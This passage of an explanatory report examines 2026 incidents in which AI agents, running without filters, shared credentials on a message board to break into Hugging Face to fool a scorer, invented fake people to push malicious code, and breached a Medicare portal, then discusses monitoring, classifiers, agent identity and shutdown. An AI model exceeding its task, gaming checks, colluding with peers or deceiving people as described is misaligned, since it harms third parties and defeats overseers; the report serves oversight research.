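| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
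| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| A reset of the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and it thinks the two most common reasons were often hard to tell apart. Even so, only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so most seem to have joined without being told to. Many had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, but hoped to find something interesting and share it.

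The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. Their instructions were to use only the named flaw, and METR saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was part of the job. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, but there were exceptions. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another discovered it could send email from a compromised account, and asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Agent 38148c, which had found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the agent that had asked accepted the veto.

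No agent is known to have alerted a person. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts, the records of each agent's reasoning and actions, and found only three to six agents that had considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Some instead raised their concerns on the message board, treating the other agents as the authority. The coding teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied showed a similar diffusion of responsibility.

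### What caused it

An impossible task gives an agent a reason to look for another way to pass, but many people given a broken exam question would complain or leave it blank. OpenAI had trained its internal research model to be highly persistent, and found that agents given more room to reason were more likely to end up on the board. When it reviewed the model's training, it also found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by cheating or by exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings. Both kinds of behaviour became more common during training runs that contributed to the model.

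Subagent training may explain why the agents turned to each other. OpenAI trains its leading models to divide work among a small number of subagents, which exchange information through an official tool. OpenAI believes this taught the model that collaboration is useful, and that the model kept collaborating when the tool was switched off. In some training runs, agents left notes in shared places for their own use or as a test, and other agents found them and began to collaborate. Training then rewarded the behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, became much more common.

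A researcher suggested to METR that the same training might explain why agents accepted work from strangers, but investigating this was outside the agreed scope.

OpenAI's theory is plausible, but the published evidence doesn't isolate the effect of subagent training. That would require comparing the model with a version that hadn't had this training. A more direct explanation is that the model may have learned that message boards exist and are useful, since OpenAI trained it while agents were using the earlier one. In either case, the habit was stored in the model's weights, so it could survive the move to a fresh server in July that erased the agents' messages.

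Other agents' messages made matters worse by supplying credentials and working techniques that most agents hadn't found for themselves, and by making the attack seem acceptable because everyone else was taking part.

#### Whether ordinary safeguards would have stopped it

For the test, OpenAI had switched off its filters against dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents also had simpler general instructions than those in OpenAI's products.

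OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have caught the activity, and that the filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. The scaffold and instructions from its products also made agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task.

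This is decent evidence that a customer's agent would be much less likely to behave this way. It is less reassuring about the agents inside OpenAI, which ran without those safeguards for a reason that applies to any test of a model's full hacking ability. A low rate of bad behaviour per agent also protects less when agents share what they find. Agent 38148c found both the credentials and the first flaw, and hundreds of others then used them.

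Detecting the activity might not have stopped it either. In June, OpenAI's monitoring caught agents using a message board, and staff let the run continue. OpenAI has since changed its rules, and staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

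### How far to trust the accounts

Two METR staff members and Redwood's researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. The investigators couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

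The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which used about $400,000 of computing credits. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but aren't confident they would have detected it.

Critics objected that an inquiry on these terms wasn't independent. OpenAI had set the limits, could remove non-public information from the report, and could refuse to invite METR back if it disliked the results. One critic wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom given to US air-crash investigators.

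METR concedes some of this in its report. It depends on good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outside investigators, and it acknowledges that these concerns affected its decisions about drafting and redactions. But it stands by its conclusions and states that OpenAI removed nothing important to them except where noted in the text. It took no payment apart from the computing credits.

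The critics' objection matters most for what the inquiry left out. The transcripts OpenAI first provided covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack, but after METR pointed out the problem, OpenAI supplied a set covering over 90% of the activity on the board. The explanation of how the model learned to behave this way still comes only from OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also points out that OpenAI didn't publish the exact prompt it gave the agents.

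#### Reading motives from chains of thought

The computer scientist Cal Newport raises a different objection in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*. Studies have shown that a model's chain of thought can be a plausible story that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Models have also read a great deal of science fiction about rogue AI, and may imitate it when they write about themselves. Newport therefore argues that it "borders on research malpractice" to present selected extracts as signs of a single conscious being with malicious intent.

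Newport at first described the "swarm" as an ordinary arrangement in which a few agents launch subagents. On 1 September, after looking more closely at METR's report, Newport added a correction saying that OpenAI had been running many hundreds of separate agents at once.

The objection is a good reason to be cautious about the table of motives and about words like "gut" in an agent's reasoning. It is a weaker reason to doubt the account of what the agents did, which is also based on their messages and the traces they left in Hugging Face's systems. Their actions are also consistent with the fear they expressed about the scorer. They kept working for days after they had found the flags, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flags.

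One of Newport's readers made a related argument that treating the agents as if they had goals leads to testable predictions. For instance, if the agents hadn't believed the check was real, they should have done far less to get around it. Researchers could test this by telling some agents exactly how the scorer works and comparing them with agents that weren't told. The result would be informative whether or not the chains of thought were accurate.

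### A similar incident with Mythos 5

Agents running on another company's model did something similar later that month, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI's training. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on a hacking challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, which occurred in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

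Most of the actions were connected to one Mythos 5 agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several fake people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions had caused real harm.

The agents cooperated much as OpenAI's did, though on a far smaller scale. One posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. The ten runs can't all count as independent failures, so nine in 43 is a poor estimate of how often a Mythos 5 agent would do this by itself.

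AISI had also switched off the models' hacking filters, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge legitimately, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation.

This case differed from OpenAI's in two important ways. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they didn't have to break out of anything to reach it. The main Mythos 5 agent also worked hard to deceive people, whereas METR found that OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer and only rarely seemed concerned with deceiving humans. AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

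AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no real-time monitoring of the agents' actions and is now introducing it.

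## Why human review falls behind

AISI's staff took three days to notice what their agents were doing, and OpenAI took more than a week to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both organisations had records of the agents' actions, but nobody was reading them closely enough at the time. Agents produce such records faster than people can read them, even when the agents do nothing unusual.

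A company can have people approve each action before the agent takes it, read a sample of actions afterwards, or respond when software raises an alarm. With enough agents, people approve actions out of habit, samples miss patterns, and there are more alarms than people can handle.

### Approving every action

Suppose a company has 10,000 agents that each take 200 actions a day, or two million in total. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action and can concentrate for six hours a day can check 720. The company would need about 2,800 reviewers to check everything, or one for every 3.6 agents. Each agent would have to save more than a quarter of one person's working time to make up for the time spent reviewing it. Even for a short command, 30 seconds is often too little time to work out what it will do.

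Individual programmers face the same problem on a smaller scale. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. A better test of carelessness is whether people stop a plainly dangerous command.

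Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to measure how often people refuse dangerous requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and some of the decline may be due to differences between fast and slow clickers.

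The testers had less to lose than programmers at work, because the code wasn't theirs and they were using a test environment. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to justify replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. Even if ordinary users rejected dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

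Many users had already stopped reviewing each action. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off approval requests altogether or told the agent not to ask again about a command-line action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests off.

People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them about something larger. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single actions. They may have rejected many safe plans because they preferred another approach, but they had at least read them. Similarly, Kai, an engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, usually runs three or four sessions at once and looks in when necessary, but goes back to checking each step when the work affects other teams.

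### Reading a sample

Harrow could check a random 1% of its agents' actions, which would take 28 reviewers. They would soon notice common faults, because a fault that affects one action in 100 would appear about 200 times in each day's sample.

It works badly for a rare incident that unfolds over several steps. Suppose an agent emails a confidential price list to a stranger, and that this takes five actions, from finding the file to sending the message. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the five is:

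1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.049, or 4.9%

Even then, the reviewer will probably see only one step, such as an agent opening a price list, and have no reason to object. The chance that the sample includes two or more steps is about one in 1,000. To have a 50% chance of seeing at least one step, Harrow would need 360 reviewers to check about 13% of all actions.

Harrow could instead pick 100 agents at random and read everything they did that day. This takes the same amount of reading but shows each action in context. The sample has only a 1% chance of including the agent that sent the price list, but if it does, the reviewer will see all five steps in order. Reading whole transcripts therefore makes an incident easier to understand, but the reviewer is less likely to see any of it. Neither kind of sample helps much when agents share the work, because harm divided among several agents may not be visible in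 any single transcript.

### Responding to alarms

An alarm lets people ignore most of what agents do. Suppose one action in 100,000 at Harrow is harmful, which makes 20 a day, and that monitoring software catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It would raise about 20 true alarms a day and about 2,000 false ones. In general, the share of alarms that are true is:

ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

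Here p is the share of actions that are harmful, h is the share of harmful actions that the software catches, and f is the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags. With Harrow's figures, the result is just under 1%. The software is very accurate by ordinary standards, but there are so many harmless actions that a tiny error rate produces a hundred false alarms for every harmful action caught.

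The software is still very useful because it narrows two million actions to about 2,020 for review, including nearly all the harmful ones. Three people could check those at 30 seconds each. But an alarm usually needs more thought, and at 15 minutes each Harrow would need 84 people. They would also learn that almost every alarm is false, which encourages the same habit as a stream of approval requests.

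Raising the software's catch rate from 99% to 100% would barely help, because it would stop only one more harmful action every five days. The rate of false alarms would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.001%, for half the alarms to be true. Harrow could reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but the software would then miss more harmful actions.

Harmful actions may also come in bursts, because copies of one model tend to fail together. A team that can handle 2,020 alarms on a normal day could receive several times as many during an incident. People can also misjudge a true alarm even when they have time to review it, as OpenAI's staff did with the message board in June.

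The attack on Hugging Face shows how much human review depends on finding the right records. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is one every 12 seconds, so three reviewers at a time could have kept up if they had known which records to read. But they would have had to find those records among those of tens of thousands of agents taking the test.

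### Work that nobody checks

Faster agents also leave more finished work waiting for a person to review. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes this at Google's Office of the CTO, where people and agents build software together. Once agents were writing code quickly, the bottleneck became reviewing it and combining it with the rest of the software.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. It concluded that some parts of that work are becoming automated, "but humans remain involved". However, people can be involved without reviewing the work, as when a programmer tells an agent what to change but doesn't read the result.

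In May 2026 METR considered a more worrying kind of unreviewed activity, in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission. It had studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" of this kind, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a priority (*Progress Report*, 2026).

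METR was judging what was possible, and did not report finding such a deployment. The reassuring part of its judgement assumes that someone has a reason to investigate. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and companies have since released stronger models.

### Handing the job to AI

Companies have responded by having AI do much of the reviewing. In Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August, a classifier checks each tool call. It is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. A blocked agent usually finds a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

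Anthropic gave the classifier the same dangerous commands that it had shown to its testers. The classifier blocked 89% of them, and its success rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a tired person adds very little as a second check. People might do better if they saw only the few requests the classifier flagged as doubtful, but the experiment didn't test this.

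Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

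Determined attacks are harder to catch. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Apollo designed the attacks to expose weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use is probably different.

The classifier can also block harmless actions. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, but some of those blocks were presumably correct. A mistaken block does less damage than a false alarm, because the agent can often find another way to do the job without taking up anyone's time.

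### What an investigation costs

Anthropic describes the extra computing needed to check a single tool call as small, and has stopped charging many customers for it. It takes far more work to find out afterwards what a large group of agents did and why.

METR's inquiry into the July incident used about $400,000 of model time on about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 per transcript. If Harrow spent as much on each agent's daily record, it would pay about $3 million a day. Harrow's records would be much shorter and wouldn't normally need such close study, but at that price a company can't treat every alarm as a major incident.

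People could not have read the transcripts in the time available. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged a conservative two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, each would take about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The three investigators, reading six hours every day, would have needed about 20 years to read them all.

AI made the inquiry possible but also gave the investigators more to read. METR's analysis agents, many of which managed their own subagents, wrote well over 1,000 pages. Their reports were often hard to understand and didn't always highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could, but each extract needed a lot of context, so they often had to accept the agents' account.

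METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder, outside researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Its May study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If each investigation took a month, one team would need almost four years to complete them all.

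### Reviewers that make excuses

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR relied on most, sometimes played down what it read. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked another analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first summary may have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the project's owner might have too.

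A reviewer that reasons this way could excuse the conduct that people most need to know about. In July, agents had treated each other's approval as permission, and here the reviewer accepted the same justification.

The reason for this is less clear. Sol may have been lenient because it shared habits with the agents it was judging. Most of those agents ran on a different model, but OpenAI had trained both. Or any model may tend to adopt the viewpoint of a long document that explains, step by step, why each action made sense. Giving the same transcripts to another company's model would help to distinguish these explanations. If shared habits are the cause, using another company's model as the reviewer should help. If long transcripts are persuasive in themselves, it may be better to show the reviewer the actions without the agent's reasoning, although that reasoning often reveals what an agent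 was trying to do.

Some of the mistakes had nothing to do with leniency. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Better prompts helped somewhat. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no human researcher could have had that much time.

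### More coverage than people ever provided

Supporters of machine review can fairly reply that its critics compare it with full human review, which few companies ever had for their programmers' commands or their clerks' emails. A classifier that checks every tool call covers 100 times as many as Harrow's 28 reviewers could, and it works as well at midnight as in the morning. In one long session at Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent from deleting training jobs that were using hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

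METR's May study found that monitoring at AI companies had also caught many instances of harmful behaviour in practice, although the quality of the monitoring varied. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but METR thought this would be very hard for the models of the time.

The reply is a convincing argument for machine checks over routine human approval, but a less convincing reason to stop worrying, because checking every action separately can still miss a pattern across many of them. A company also needs some way to find out what its automatic reviewer misses, and random checks would be slow at Harrow. If people spent 417 person-days examining 300,000 approved actions and found nothing wrong, they could conclude only that the true rate of harm was probably below one in 100,000.

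Planting known dangerous actions, as Anthropic did with its testers, is much quicker. A few hundred planted actions would give a reasonable estimate of what share the reviewer catches. But this tests the reviewer only on the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant, and few people would have thought to plant a message board.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business depends on. If one in 1,000 of Harrow's actions fell into that category, 28 people could spend five minutes on each. Harrow would need the same number of people to look at a random 1% of its actions for 30 seconds each. But it would have to identify the high-stakes actions in advance, and it might not count opening a price list as one.

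## Identifying agents, limiting them and assigning responsibility

A company needs fewer reviewers if its agents can do less damage before anyone checks their work. For example, the wholesaler's ordering agent orders 2,000 units from a supplier's website, relying on a price that another agent misread as £4.10 instead of £41.00. The bill will be £82,000 rather than the expected £8,200.

Before accepting the order, the supplier would want to know who sent it, who authorised it and up to what amount, and whom to contact if it looks wrong. At present, its website may receive only a username and password.

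### Who sent the order

Inside the wholesaler, the answer should be in a registry of the company's agents. Microsoft recommends that companies know who created each agent, which systems it connects to and what data it can reach. The entry should also name an owner, here Martin, the purchasing manager, so that nobody forgets the agent the way they forgot Ines's.

A registry that relies on people to fill it in will miss many agents, as the surveys of unknown agents suggest. It works better if the company's systems refuse unregistered agents. But the company can enforce this only on systems it controls, and an agent that uses an employee's login looks like the employee. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys.

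The supplier can't see the wholesaler's registry, so its website needs another way to recognise the agent. Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask bots to keep away from some or all pages. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that these bans often apply to a named type of bot, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. But a bot supplies its own name, so it can give a false one, or it can ignore the file. An agent that works through an ordinary browser may look like any other visitor. The supplier could therefore turn away a customer's agent and still let in a bot that copies its price list for a competitor.

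Digital signatures would make false names much harder to use. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on this called Web Bot Auth. An agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published one. Someone who copies only the agent's name can't produce a valid signature. However, the key may belong to a company that runs agents for millions of people, and then the signature doesn't identify Martin or the wholesaler.

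*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to fill that gap. Identity binding ties an agent to a person or company, as a number plate ties a car to its registered keeper. An agent ID identifies a single instance and could link its subagents to it. Identity binding would also make it harder for one person to pose as many people, as happened on Moltbook, where account holders had an average of 88 agents each.

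Identity binding reduces privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and expose people to harassment, and that leaked records of an agent's activity would help attackers choose whom to target. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name, so that a website would know somebody was answerable for the agent without knowing who. The intermediary would reveal the name only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

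A genuine ID also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An agent that falls for a prompt injection or misreads a price still has a valid signature. Chan and colleagues suggest that an ID could carry certificates, for instance about how much human oversight the agent has, but certificates can mislead too. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking, and one study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

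### On whose authority

Many websites already let people give software limited access to their accounts. When someone clicks "allow" to connect a calendar app, the website uses a standard called OAuth to issue the app a token that lets it do certain things without the person's password. South and colleagues want to extend this system to agents. A website could then verify that it was dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acted for a particular user, and that the user had permitted this type of action.

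The permission should be narrow. Martin could tell the ordering agent to stay within a budget, but the model may misread the instruction or fail to follow it. South and colleagues suggest turning such instructions into rules that software enforces. Martin's rule might allow orders from one supplier, up to £10,000 a week, until 31 December.

Putting an end date on permissions helps with forgotten agents. If Ines's agent had needed a new permission every three months, it would have stopped unless someone at the wholesaler took responsibility for it. But people who approve 97% of an agent's requests will probably renew most permissions without much thought. A permission that expires at an inconvenient time also encourages people to work around it, as Ines's colleague did by reconnecting the agent through the shared account.

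#### When an agent passes its permission on

Delegation gets harder when an agent hands part of its work to subagents. Chan and colleagues point out that an OAuth token can't link subagents to the agent that created them. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that OAuth worked well for a single handover, but that no deployed standard let a website verify a chain of handovers.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, would require the receiving system to check every link in the delegation chain. No agent could pass on more permission than it had. The proposal also recommends time limits and allows a cap on the chain's length.

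That rule is enough for permissions such as "may read this folder", but not for money. Suppose an orchestrator with a £10,000 limit gives each of five subagents a £10,000 limit. No subagent has a higher limit than the orchestrator, but together they can spend £50,000. The customer-service agents in the *EAIR* experiments overspent in much the same way. The safe arrangement is to deduct every agent's purchases from a single £10,000 balance. Somebody has to run that balance, and if the agents buy from several websites, it has to work across all of them.

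The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to bring companies together on problems like these. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three parts: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the same month, consists mostly of questions, including how companies might identify agents and what support they see for new protocols.

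Otsuka and colleagues thought the ideas in NIST's concept paper were sound but noted that it gave no guidance on implementation, so a company couldn't have used it in April to choose particular controls. By August NIST was arguing that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) appeared on NIST's website in October.

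### Within what limits

A spending limit of £10,000 should stop the mistaken order, but only if the software compares it with the actual charge of £82,000. If the scaffold checks the agent's estimate of £8,200 instead, the order goes through. A limit therefore works best when the supplier's website or the wholesaler's bank applies it at the point of payment, outside the system that contains the error.

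Even there, the limit only caps the loss. If the agent had ordered 200 units, the bill would have been £8,200, ten times the expected amount but still within the limit. A lower limit would catch more mistakes, but it would also hold up more legitimate orders until a person approved them.

Rate limits, which restrict how often an agent can send requests, would have helped with the jammed queue in Anthropic's experiment. But a limit on each agent doesn't restrict an owner who can create more agents. If a website allowed each agent 60 requests an hour, someone with 88 agents could send 5,280. To prevent this, the website has to apply the limit to the owner, so it needs some form of identity binding.

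Chan and colleagues also suggest agent channels, which are separate entrances to a website for software traffic only. The supplier could set different limits there, or close the channel in an emergency without interrupting human customers. Operators would have a reason to send their agents through the channel if it were faster and more reliable than the ordinary website. Operators who wanted to hide what their agents were doing might still avoid it, and the usual tests for telling bots from people are unreliable.

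### Who can stop it, and who can trace it

Suppose the supplier notices the odd order and wants the agent to stop. Martin can switch off the agent, but switching off an orchestrator may not stop its subagents. The supplier can block the agent's login, but that protects only this supplier. The model's provider can close the wholesaler's account, which stops every agent the wholesaler runs on that provider's models, including harmless ones, but has no effect on a model that runs on the wholesaler's own computers.

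Companies should find out before an emergency whether they can stop their agents quickly. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, recommends having a way to block or terminate agents quickly and running drills to practise using it. The guidance mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the advice makes sense for anyone with a large fleet of agents.

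A useful shutdown drill would measure the time from the alarm to the final action by any agent. The attackers at Hugging Face took about one action every 12 seconds, so a shutdown that took an hour would have allowed about 300 more. But AISI found that a quick shutdown helps little without an early alarm.

Shutting down an agent also doesn't reverse what it has done, and the supplier may already have shipped the goods. Chan and colleagues therefore propose "rollbacks", ways to void or undo an agent's actions. For example, the supplier could hold any unusually large order from an agent for a day before dispatch, so that it could still be cancelled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by agents as less mature.

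#### Finding an unknown owner

If an agent gives no name, the evidence of who owns it is usually split between the website and the model's provider. The website has a record of what the agent did. The provider has a record of what the model read and wrote, linked to a customer's account, but can't see what happened on the website. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example, because nothing in the attack traffic showed the company that it should contact OpenAI.

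They propose a way to match the two records:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body puts distinctive text, such as an invented reference number, where the agent will read it.
3. The agent's scaffold sends the text to the model, so it appears in the provider's logs.
4. The provider searches its logs for that text within a short period and finds the account.

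The provider can then warn the customer or suspend the agent. In tests on real agents, the method almost always worked when the owner wasn't trying to avoid it. For owners who were, Chocron and colleagues replaced the reference number with features of the content that the agent needed for its task, and they report that these worked well.

This method doesn't require every agent to reveal its owner all the time, as a number plate would. But it works only if the provider keeps logs and cooperates, and if the agent is still active and reading. It can't trace a model running on the owner's machines. A provider must also be sure a request is legitimate, since the same search could unmask a whistleblower. Chocron and colleagues propose that providers accept only authorised requests, limit their number and record each one.

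They acknowledge that investigators can already trace individual cases by combining records from several organisations. But each investigation takes a lot of work, and agents could cause incidents faster than people can investigate them.

### The Medicare breach

An affected organisation can wait a long time to hear from an agent's owner, as an incident in Australia shows. On 19 June 2026, an agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health body, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent didn't have the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

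Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what happened next, using emails and text messages released in parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff saw the email | 84 |
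| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal had a security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials had been told | 92 |

OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026). Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems were potentially compromised. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure.

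Most of the delay came before OpenAI documented the breach, which it found in a review of billions of past runs. At least 29 more days passed before the email, which went to an address for tips from the public that the agency's staff checked once a day. *Key Practices*, published the following month, recommends coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government.

Better identification could have shortened the wait. OpenAI couldn't rely on an agent to identify itself while breaking into a portal, but the company could label the traffic leaving its network. *Key Practices* already recommends sending agents' traffic through a monitored gateway. With labelled traffic, Services Australia would have known whom to contact, although it would still have had to notice the intrusion.

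*Key Practices* also recommends letting agents reach only approved websites where possible. That is difficult for an agent whose job is to search for information. The Medicare portal offered public statistics on medical spending, so a reasonable list of approved sites for this task might well have included it.

### Who answers for the harm

An agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be sued or fined. Responsibility is fairly easy to assign in the Medicare case, because OpenAI made the model, set up the agent and employed the people in charge of it. It is harder to assign for the wholesaler's order, because Martin, the wholesaler, the model's provider and the supplier could each have prevented the loss.

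Martin chose the agent's permissions, and the wholesaler expected to profit from its work. Employers are generally liable for what their staff do in the course of their jobs, and Chan and colleagues suggest that an employee's manager and company could share responsibility for an agent's actions. The provider knew nothing about this order, but only the provider can retrain the model, and it may have seen the same mistake with many other customers. The supplier knew the true price and could have questioned an order far larger than usual.

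If one party had to pay for everything, the others would have less reason to take care. If customers bear every loss, a provider saves little by fixing a fault that costs 10,000 customers £50 a year each, or £500,000 in total, because few will complain about £50. If the provider bears every loss, the wholesaler has less reason to set a spending limit. It seems better to divide responsibility according to what each party controlled, though this requires good records. A signed permission with a £10,000 limit would show that the supplier had accepted an order it should have refused, and without that limit the wholesaler would have a weaker case.

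Records also matter when an attacker may be involved. *Key Practices* defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. By that definition, a payment to a fraudster could count if the agent made it unprompted, but not if it resulted from a prompt injection. The bank statement would look the same in both cases, so someone would have to read the transcript to tell them apart.

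#### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and misleading the public about safety. He calls this a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers or interferes with the community. He wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from these practices.

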